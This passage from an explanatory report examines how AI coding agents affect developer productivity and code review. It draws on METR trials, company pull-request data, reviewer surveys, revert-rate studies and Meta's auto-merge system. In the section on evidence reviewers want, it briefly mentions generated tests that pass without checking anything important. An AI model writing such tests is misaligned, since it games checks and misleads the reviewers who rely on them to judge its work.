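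But METR measured time and not mental load, while White and colleagues measured load but largely fixed how long the students could spend on each program. The two studies together therefore don't show that AI makes programming both slower and more tiring. A programmer might be less tired after 119 minutes at a relaxed pace than after 100 minutes of concentrated coding.

### What changed by 2026

The 19% slowdown is a result about early-2025 tools on large projects that the programmers knew very well. According to Newman, none of them had yet adopted Claude Code or Codex. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

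| Trial and group | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than these estimates, because the programmers and tasks that would have benefited most were missing from the trial. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

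Keeping even a few tasks out of the trial can hide a real effect. If a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves her 15% of her time overall. But if she keeps those three out of the trial, METR will find no saving. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

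*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and programmers and estimates a speed-up of 20%. But its author deliberately chose values that lean high, to see how much selection might matter, and doesn't offer the 20% as a best guess. METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. AI probably sped these programmers up by early 2026, but this trial can't show by how much.

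### Timing one task among several

Some participants in the second trial also found it hard to say how long an agent's task had taken them when they had worked on something unrelated while the agent ran.

Suppose the developer with the missing invoice could fix the export by hand in 40 minutes. With an agent, she spends five minutes writing the instruction, the agent runs for 30 minutes, and she reviews the result for 10. The task takes 15 minutes of her attention, 25 fewer than fixing it by hand, but 45 minutes from start to finish, which is five minutes longer.

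Counting only the time she spends attending to the agent can understate how much of her time it takes, though it seems fairer because she used the 30 minutes for a second task. If thinking about the agent makes the second task take 10 minutes longer, she will record those minutes under the second task. If she is doing that task without AI as part of the same trial, those 10 minutes will even make working without AI look slower.

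METR considers this problem less serious than the missing tasks, but it will matter more if more programmers run agents in parallel. A trial could avoid it by assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it and comparing everything they finish, so that nobody has to divide an hour between tasks. METR is considering such a trial but expects recruitment to be even harder, because participants might have to give up AI completely. Using company records of finished work wouldn't require anyone to give up AI, but it would lack random assignment.

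### What self-reports can show

Surveys are much easier to run than trials, but they rely on the same comparison that the programmers in the first trial got wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed could increase more than value if, for example, someone used AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI.

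Even the lower figures may be too high. METR employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents reported an increase of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Using AI more doesn't necessarily correct the error. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on small tasks unrelated to programming, such as adding two numbers. In one study, people expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but those who did the tasks saved about 7.5 seconds. In another, some people did two tasks with AI and others did them alone. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to believe it was faster.

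People who used AI in the first of these studies rated the work as less effortful, at 1.74 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.36 without it, and there is no reason to doubt that it felt that way. How work feels matters in itself, since a developer who feels exhausted may stop for the day whatever her reaction times are. Reviewers who say that AI-written code tires them are therefore reporting something real, but their answers are weaker evidence of whether they have become worse at finding faults.

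The same limit applies to the ratings of ParallelPilot. Participants said that switching between sessions disrupted their focus less with the tool, and they are the best source on how disruptive it felt. But a dashboard could make switching more pleasant without making it less demanding. Researchers could test this by having developers wear the vibrating motor while they supervise one, two and three agents, and rate their effort after each session. If reaction times rose with each added agent while the ratings stayed level, developers who relied on how they felt would keep adding agents after their attention was already stretched. The researchers would also need to plant faults in the agents' code, because slower button presses alone wouldn't show that developers had missed anything.

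## A company that doubled its output of code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of a mid-sized software company, which show what developers and reviewers did, regardless of how easy the work felt. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to merge twice as many pull requests with the help of AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes well over a year before the target and ten months after it.

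The company reached the target in the tenth month. In early 2025, developers active in a given month opened 21.2 pull requests on average. In April 2026 they opened 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. Changes in staff don't explain the increase, because the output of the 246 developers who were active throughout rose slightly more, to 2.3 times its earlier level. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

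### How much of the increase came from AI

The figure of 2.09 compares two dates, so it includes everything that changed at the company between them. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues relied on the fact that developers adopted it in different months. They dated each developer's start from the usage logs of Cursor and Claude Code. According to these logs, 451 of the 564 developers with at least three active months started using AI, and 113 never did.

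Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests in the month before she starts using AI and 30 in a later month. Over the same period, colleagues who don't use AI go from 20 to 25. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.25, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.25, or 1.2. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, or a staggered one when people start using AI at different times.

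In slightly simplified notation, the model behind the main estimate is

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta_1 A_{it} + \beta_2 \log(1 + C_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests that developer $i$ opened in month $t$. Her usual level of output is $\alpha_i$, and $\gamma_t$ is whatever affected everyone that month, such as a holiday or pressure from the target. $A_{it}$ is 1 if she used AI that month and 0 if she didn't, and $C_{i,t-1}$ is the number of lines AI had written for her by the end of the previous month. So $\beta_1$ measures the jump when she starts, $\beta_2$ measures how her output grows as she uses AI more, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is what the model leaves unexplained.

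At the usage levels of April 2026, the initial jump contributes 0.11 and accumulated use another 0.27, for a total of 0.38. He and colleagues' main estimate is therefore that AI multiplied developers' output of pull requests by $e^{0.38}$, or 1.46. Output rose by only about 12% when developers started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

This holds only if the developers who took up AI would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues. Their output was flat before they started, which supports the assumption. But the same jump would appear if they had decided to change how they worked in the month they installed Claude Code. The estimate of how much accumulated use contributed is less certain, because developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines. Of the 113 developers who never used AI according to the logs, 36 had nonetheless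 opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as made with AI. If AI helped them, the comparison understates its benefit.

He and colleagues also tried two stricter methods that compare each developer only with colleagues who hadn't yet started, so that nobody is measured against someone whose own output is still climbing. These methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, compared with 42% in the basic model, and neither of the lower figures is statistically significant by the usual threshold. The researchers argue that the stricter methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the company-wide surge of early 2026 to the time period instead of to AI. That's reasonable, but it makes the size of the effect depend heavily on how one interprets a few months. AI probably did raise output at this company, and an increase to 1.5 times is plausible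 but uncertain.

Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. However, AI may write wordier code, and the researchers couldn't measure what the added lines accomplish. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain in output.

Adoption also raised output more in newer repositories, by 44% in those created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers on large, long-established projects.

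### Who reviewed the extra code

By the end of the period, AI contributed to about 90% of the company's pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

Human review didn't keep up with the increase in code changes. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, passing the share with human review within months of the target. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes by itself.

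These shares give a poor idea of the amounts because the total was growing so fast. The table converts them to numbers of pull requests, starting from 100 in early 2025. The conversion is rough and assumes that the starting shares apply to the same months as the starting volume.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
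| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| None | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

The number of changes that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold between April 2025 and April 2026. But reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes, so the company was doing more substantive review than it had a year earlier. The volume of pull requests per reviewer doubled, but because a third of pull requests bypassed human reviewers, the number each reviewer handled rose to only about 1.6 times its earlier level.

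The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. A few people did a very large number of reviews, so the median reviewer reviews only occasionally. A developer who made the time could surely comment in more than three reviews a month, so the steady figure may reflect how much time people were willing to set aside more than any limit on their attention.

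Silent approvals could have increased for several reasons. Reviewers may have checked less because the code was usually fine, as research on complacency would predict. They may have got better at recognising safe changes. Or an automated reviewer may have already pointed out a missing test, leaving the human with nothing to add. The records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

When He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, they found that the two were equally likely to get a human review. Human review therefore declined for hand-written changes too, which suggests that the decline had more to do with volume and company rules than with trust in agents.

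Automated review let the company merge more, but it may not have made the reviewers' job easier. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, found that those who used AI for review had no less difficulty with the volume of reviews than those who didn't.

### Longer waits in review

After the target came in, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after controlling for the size of the change. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. In the view of He and colleagues, this means that reviewers engaged more with the code and that authors didn't have to redo more of it.

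The 20% refers to elapsed time, though, so if a reviewer asks a question in the morning and reads the answer the next day, the whole interval counts. The author may cause some of the delay herself. If a reviewer asks why the agent copied in the final invoice instead of correcting the loop, she has to find out, whereas she could have answered at once if she had written the line herself. She may also have other agent sessions waiting for her. The AI-labelled changes may also have been harder in ways that their size doesn't show.

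The company kept up with its higher output by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review, which never got back to its old speed. Before volume took off, one in ten pull requests with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from the first commit (a saved set of edits) to the merge. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Across all merged pull requests, the equivalent figure peaked at 66 hours in 2025 and then fell.

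He et al. recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

### What revert rates can and can't show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. It should have risen if all this had let much more faulty code through, so that doesn't seem to have happened. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed fairly stable, going from 91% to 85%, but this means little because the approval process had become more lenient.

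The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-labelled changes soon after merging them. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the seven days after an AI-labelled change than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were probably just busier. The difference between these two increases could easily be due to chance.

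This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. It can't rule out a slower decline, partly because people revert a faulty change only if they notice the fault and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes are faulty, and people notice four of them and revert two. Weaker review then lets 15 faulty changes through. People notice six of them but still revert only two, because agents have made repairs so quick. The revert rate stays at 2%, although the number of faulty changes has risen by half.

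In the invoice example, a team that discovered the crash for customers with no invoices would add a line to handle the empty list rather than bring back the version that omits the last row. *ReDef* (2025), a study of 22 software projects, found that reverts made up only about 13% of the changes that corrected something. The researchers also discarded about half of the reverted changes they examined, mostly because nobody had recorded a clear reason for undoing them.

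Another limitation of the company's figures is that they count pull requests that *are* reverts, not those that someone later reverted. AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this may only be because people don't need an agent to undo a change. Reverts per developer rose by 1.4 times at April 2026 usage, but total output rose by 1.8 times.

Follow-up fixes would catch some of the repairs that reverts miss, but the check counts only fixes by the original author within two weeks, and 45.5% of changes had such a fix within seven days, related or not. The check also compares AI-labelled changes with others from the same months. Both received less human review than before, so the comparison wouldn't show whether weaker review had let more faults into both. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by 2.6 times over the whole period, faster than any other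 kind. Developers may have had more new faults to fix, or AI may have made it worth fixing old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no data from the company's issue tracker.

Studies elsewhere have mostly found that developers revert agents' code no more often than human code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, though they reverted commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human commits. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found no significant difference between Claude Code and humans, but it put Claude Code's revert rate at 10.5%. That study counted merged pull requests over 90 days instead of single commits, which must explain part of the gap. Because the two estimates for Claude Code differ almost tenfold, a low revert rate is hard to interpret without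 knowing how it was defined.

Other measures have the same problem. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examines how long code stays unmodified after a merge. In 15 of 22 versions of the analysis, people changed code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, sooner than human code. Only three versions showed this after the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together. Code from agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code.

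The clearest example of problems that revert rates don't show comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written changes at a very large company over a year. The revert rate for AI-generated changes was about 0.9 times the human rate, but reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before merging, and the changes took 1.19 times as long to merge. Part of the difference is due to size, since the median AI-generated change had 89 lines and the median human one 33, and the researchers didn't adjust these figures for it. Once in use, functions written mainly by AI also showed about 5% more growth in processing power use and 8% more in memory use than human-written ones. A slight increase in memory use is unlikely to prompt a revert, but many such increases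 can add up to a significant expense for a company of that size.

Many problems in AI-written code may be of this quiet kind. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), 89.3% of the problems found in AI-authored commits were "code smells", signs of poor structure in code that may still work. There is also some evidence of more serious problems. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review article, reports that bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than individual productivity among 22,000 developers. The review took these figures from Faros, a software vendor, so they deserve caution. By contrast, *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no broad decline in quality in open-source projects that had adopted AI, and the only rise it found in bug fixes, 13%, could be due to chance.

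None of these measures would detect a loss of understanding. If a developer merges a correct repair to the invoice export without learning why the row was missing, nobody has to revert or fix the change. A colleague who would once have learned the reason by reviewing the change no longer sees it. The next person to change the export then takes longer, but by that point it looks like an ordinary slow task.

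### From pull requests to releases

Customers benefit from pull requests only when the company releases the software, but He and colleagues had no release records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from single lines of code to published releases. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to be using AI at the time of adoption were probably using it privately.

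Five to seven months after adoption, developers changed 17.3 times as many lines as before, made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. These figures add up separate estimates for autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone, so they describe someone who adopts all three. The figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone, which can't publish releases themselves.

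Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that each stage requires. If output at one stage grows by a factor $A$ while people put the same effort into the next stage, output there grows by

$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1 - \theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the next stage depends on the previous stage's output, and $\sigma$ is how easily extra output can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are $\theta = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, which give $\rho = -3$. Doubling the number of pull requests would then multiply output at the next stage by 1.43, and releases, one stage later, by 1.25. Even an unlimited supply of pull requests would multiply the next stage's output by only 1.59. The researchers call their model highly stylised, so these figures illustrate how the effect of a doubling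 can shrink but do not forecast what would happen at He and colleagues' company.

Counting releases may exaggerate the decline, because a team that publishes a new version every two weeks will have the same number of releases however much it puts into each. Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, where every new product counts separately. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps didn't rise. That could mean the added apps are poor, or that customers take time to find them.

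Review is also only part of the remaining human work, so the results don't show how much of the decline is due to review. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes the researchers as saying that developers still have to test and polish a product and adapt it to its market.

The model also assumes that AI-written code contributes nothing until a person has reviewed it. The company that He and colleagues studied merged many AI-written changes without human review. If automated checks are good enough for those changes, the company removed a bottleneck, and its customers should eventually see more of the benefit than the model predicts. If they aren't, it has postponed part of the work until something breaks. Demirer and colleagues can't settle this either, because they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

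## What 2,590 developers say about reviewing AI-written code

The records that He and colleagues analysed show that human review fell, but not what reviewing was like or why people approved so much without comment. Kaia Newman, Christian Bird, Jenna Butler and Emerson Murphy-Hill asked reviewers directly for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 others there. They don't name the company, but they call it "our company", and three of the four work at Microsoft.

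### Who answered

Most of the interviewees were among the most frequent commenters on pull requests in two large repositories, so they review far more than most developers. For the survey, the researchers drew a random sample of people who had commented on any repository in the previous six weeks, emailed 28,130 of them, and collected answers from 29 July to 21 August 2026. About 9% gave usable answers and 6% finished the survey. The median respondent had ten years' experience and spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review.

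The main results are less certain than a sample of 2,590 suggests, because most of the before-and-after figures rest on about 240 to 320 answers. About 40% of respondents were asked about the difficulties of review, and the rest were asked about using AI to review code. Only people who had worked as developers before their colleagues used AI could compare the two periods, and each of them saw only some of the comparisons. With 316 answers, chance could move a figure by five or six percentage points, which is too little to matter for the largest differences.

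Non-response could matter more. Of the respondents, 62% said that keeping up with reviews had been difficult over the previous six weeks. If developers who were struggling were twice as likely as others to answer the email, the true share would be about 45%.

The comparisons also depend on memory, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged a similar comparison. A respondent whose team lost two people in the same period might attribute the extra work to AI.

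### Changes too large, and too many of them

The researchers distinguish two strains on a reviewer's attention. A single pull request can be too large to hold in mind, or there can be too many pull requests to keep up with.

Of the developers who compared, 60% said they met oversized changes more often than before AI, and 13% said less often. Large changes can be hard to review because the reviewer has to keep earlier files in mind. If an agent repairs the invoice export by changing 14 files, she may need to remember what the third file now does to judge the ninth, and she may have forgotten by then. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Singh and others that suggests why this matters. When 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code, they accepted more of the incorrect ones when the code was more complex.

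When eight small pull requests come from different parts of a program, the reviewer can understand each one easily but has to recall a different part of the program every time. Of the 825 people who answered a question about whether keeping up had become harder or easier, 56% said harder and 22% said easier.

Relieving one strain can make the other worse. Splitting the 14-file change into five pull requests would make each one readable, but it would also add four items to the queue, and the reviewer might see the fifth part days after the first. Reviewing related changes together would help, and 21% of respondents reported doing more of this.

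*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change people merged at Meta had about twice as many significant lines as a year earlier, and that monthly changes per developer rose 51%. Together, these imply about three times as many lines per developer each month. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

### Less thorough and more tired

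Reviewers say they have responded by reading less closely. Compared with before AI, 47% said they more often reviewed code less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19% said they did so less often. Pressure to review faster was more frequent for 42% and less frequent for 13%. One interviewee said of code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another thought managers allowed for the time AI takes to write code but not for the time needed to review it.

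Most respondents (56%) also felt that review was more draining than before, while 24% disagreed. Just over half (53%) said they had less patience and focus for it, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt expected to stay in full control of the code but had lost the patience to read it line by line.

Like other reports of felt effort, these answers don't show whether reviewers miss more faults. The answer "less thoroughly than I wanted" also depends on how thorough the reviewer wanted to be. Someone who trusts agents less than she trusts her colleagues may now want to check more, and so fall short of her own standard while reading as closely as ever. But some behavioural evidence suggests that reviewers check less as they get used to agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests approved more of them and commented less as they gained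 experience.

The load may also fall unevenly. In *The Pulse*, Gergely reports hearing that some developers approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real objection, while those who still read carefully feel overloaded by poor AI-written code. If this is common, the developers who give the most useful reviews may also be the most tired.

### When the author hasn't read the code

Much of the extra work comes from authors who submit code they don't understand. Among respondents, 49% said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said it had become less common. 42% said they more often spent extra time working out a change that the author had explained badly, and 25% said they did so less often.

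Suppose the agent that repairs the invoice export also adds a check that rejects invoices with a negative total. The reviewer doesn't know whether the author wanted this. If the company records refunds as negative invoices, the check will reject them. She asks the author, who hadn't noticed the check and passes the question to the agent. The agent gives a plausible reason, which the reviewer now has to assess. The author could have deleted the check in a minute before submitting. One interviewee often asks authors whether they meant to include something, and they often say no. Another tried to coach an agent through the developer who submitted the change, and the agent still didn't get it right.

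Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, call this "reviewability debt", meaning the work left to the reviewer when a change lacks explanation, testing or ownership. Both of their papers draw on the same survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited mostly through public projects and LinkedIn. When asked what makes them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 65% chose a vague, generic description, and 51% chose a very large change that nobody had divided up. A developer who saves time by not reading her agent's code may therefore wait longer for a review.

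Authors have improved in some ways, though. At the multinational company, 47% of respondents said descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before, while 20% said more often. Respondents also saw the same mistakes less often across pull requests, and 31% felt disrespected by authors less often, compared with 22% who felt it more often. Agents may explain some of the improvement, since they readily write a description for every change, though interviewees complained that these descriptions leave out why the change was made.

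The interviewees were more critical of authors than the survey respondents were. They reviewed much more code, and one of their repositories contains many old programs, where agents tend to copy outdated patterns. Careless authors may be a serious problem for the busiest reviewers and a smaller one for everyone else.

### Why a colleague's reputation helps less

Reviewers have always read some people's code more closely than others'. Suppose 2 in every 100 changes that an experienced colleague writes by hand have a serious fault, and 10 in 100 of a newcomer's do. A reviewer with limited time should spend more of it on the newcomer's code. If both now submit an agent's code without reading it, the rate might be 6 in 100 for each, and the reviewer can no longer use the colleague's record to decide how closely to read. If the colleague corrects the agent's code before submitting it, her rate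 may still be 2 in 100, but the reviewer usually can't see whether she did. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny she would give an intern's.

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. For human-written ones, 78% said the author's track record influenced their initial trust. For AI-written ones, 58% said the expertise of the person who prompted the AI did, and 32% said the AI tool's reputation did. The size of the change mattered to more respondents when AI had written it (58% compared with 45%), perhaps because a reviewer can judge size without knowing anything about the author.

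Reviewers also said they would need different evidence before approving AI-written code. Tests that cover the risky behaviour were the most common answer for human-written code (41%) but fell to 24% for AI-written code. The most common answer there was the reviewer's own reasoning through all the critical cases, which rose from 29% to 55%. Some respondents had seen generated tests that pass without checking anything important. Reasoning through every critical case takes much more concentration than reading a list of tests, so a reviewer who does this will tire sooner.

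People may be less strict about AI-written code in practice than they say they are. In Singh and others' experiment with 385 developers, telling participants that an AI rather than a person had written the code had no detectable effect on what they accepted. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author.

### What reviewers say has improved

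Most respondents (71%) agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In the part of the survey about AI review, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse; 68% said it had made them faster and 11% slower. Reviewers most often used AI to understand a pull request (79%), and 67% used it to discuss and refine their comments.

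These answers are compatible with the reports of less thorough review. A developer with twice as many changes to check may read each one less closely than she did two years ago but still review it better with an AI summary than without one.

The shift to design is partly an improvement. If software has already found a missing test or a misspelt name, a reviewer can think about whether an export feature should handle refunds. But she may also look only at the design because she has no time for the rest. Interviewees also said that developers now discuss designs less in advance, since an agent can build a version quickly. The reviewer may therefore be the first colleague to consider the design, and she then has to reject finished code to change it.

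It is also risky for reviewers to move to higher-level concerns if AI review doesn't cover the lower-level ones. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes existing AI reviewers as commenting too much on style and too little on correctness and security. In the survey, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. Code that looks right but is subtly wrong had become more common for 40% of respondents and less common for 26%. One interviewee described an AI-written patch for a mail program that fixed the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it.

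Review has also lost some of its value for teaching. In the survey, 62% said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, and one interviewee described himself as passing comments through to a language model. Respondents were divided on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. Some interviewees didn't want to automate review fully because they would lose that understanding.

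### Does AI review lighten the load?

Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than those who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16), though one might expect less difficulty if AI makes reviews faster. Those who had seen AI comments on pull requests didn't report less difficulty either, nor did those who used AI for review or saw its comments more often.

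This doesn't show that AI review fails, because people with the longest queues have the most reason to use it. One interviewee wrote his own reviewing agent when he realised that reviews could fill eight hours a day. In a made-up example, 100 reviewers have long queues and 90 of them use AI, while another 100 have short queues and 60 of them use it. On a five-point scale of difficulty, AI lowers everyone's score by half a point:

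| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long queue | 4.0 (90 people) | 4.5 (10 people) |
| Short queue | 2.0 (60 people) | 2.5 (40 people) |
| Average | 3.2 | 2.9 |

AI helps each of these reviewers, yet those who use it report more difficulty on average. The real comparison is also weak because 93% of respondents had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they reviewed. If the bots save time, they do so for nearly everyone, including people who never start an AI review themselves.

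Experiments that assign the tool at random can avoid the problem, but their results are mixed. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a trial at Meta in late 2024 in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at a change when they could see AI-written fixes for review comments. When the tool's developers collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen, the delay disappeared. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%. Whether AI saves reviewers time probably depends on how much more it gives them to read.

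### Which remedies developers find useful

About 640 respondents said which remedies, other than AI review tools, they had used or seen, and picked the two most helpful. The table lists some of these remedies.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Picked it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
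| The team documents its unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks very large changes | 18% | 11% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Better ways to decide what to review first | 17% | 8% |
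| Meetings or messages about review culture | 22% | 3% |

This ranking favors widely used remedies. For instance, only 12% had encountered training, but nearly as many picked it. The researchers stress that remedies people find helpful may not improve review.

Checking by the author came first here. Among the AI review strategies, the closest equivalent also came first, with 69% having seen authors run an AI review before asking a colleague. One engineering manager asks his team to do this and runs the same review himself to check that they did. The method should remove many simple faults, but an author can pass the AI's comments straight to her agent and still not know what the code does. If she reads the code properly, she has less time for other agents. In the earlier worked example, reviewing each run reduced the number of agents a developer could keep busy from three to two, so author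 checking works partly by slowing the supply of new code.

Some reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues want rules about what evidence developers must provide with AI-written code. One would require a note on how to undo any AI-written database change. Another would ask for evidence from a screen reader when an agent changes features for blind users. It is harder to produce such evidence without running the software than to write a good description. Others would limit how many AI-written pull requests can be open at once, which protects reviewers from having too many to review, regardless of the code's quality.

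Documenting a team's conventions helps the agent that writes the code and the AI that reviews it. Thirty-two percent of respondents said AI review gave wrong feedback at least half the time because it lacked unwritten project knowledge. If the team writes down that negative invoices are refunds, an agent is less likely to reject them. But one interviewee found that agents sometimes apply written guidance more strictly than intended, which creates new work.

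Managers decide how much time developers have for review. Some interviewees felt judged on how much they merged, and one mentioned a target of three pull requests a week. Under that kind of measure, an afternoon spent reviewing a colleague's code counts against a developer because it leaves less time for their own. The researchers recommend that companies count review in performance evaluations and measure quality as well as speed. More time for review would shorten the queue, but a 14-file change would still be as hard to keep in mind.

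### Directing attention by risk

Many reviewers already choose where to focus their attention. In the survey, 57% said they now did more to prioritise what they look at within a pull request, and 36% more often assessed the risk of a change to decide how closely to read it. Software can help them choose. Gergely describes a tool at Uber that estimates the impact of each change and encourages reviewers to take extra care with risky ones. Spotlight, the tool in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, marks the parts of a single large change that most need a person's attention and explains why. However, Newman and her co-authors caution that directing reviewers' attention can make them less likely to find other faults by themselves.

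Meta goes further and lets software merge the safest changes without human review. Its system, RADAR, first checks whether a change is eligible, based on who or what wrote it and which code it touches. A statistical model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, such as an outage. An AI reviewer reads the code and rejects any change that shows a sign of risk or that it isn't confident about. Automated checks follow. By default, changes written by people qualify only if their risk scores are in the lowest 5%, while changes from some well-tested kinds of agent task can qualify if their scores are in the lowest 50%.

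In an example Adams and colleagues give of how such a score could help, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 of 10,000 changes would cause an incident, the 1,000 flagged changes contain six of them, or one in 167, and the other 9,000 contain four, or one in 2,250. A flagged change is therefore about 13 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one, and finding dangerous changes more often should help a reviewer who reads only the flagged ones stay alert. But nobody would read the four dangerous changes in the larger group unless other checks stopped them.

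RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often. Most of that difference could come from selection, since RADAR is designed to pick changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. To measure what human review would have added, Meta would have to send a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and compare incident rates. It would also need to check how well developers still know the code, because they learn nothing from a change that none of them has read.

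## Merging without human review in public repositories, and what follows

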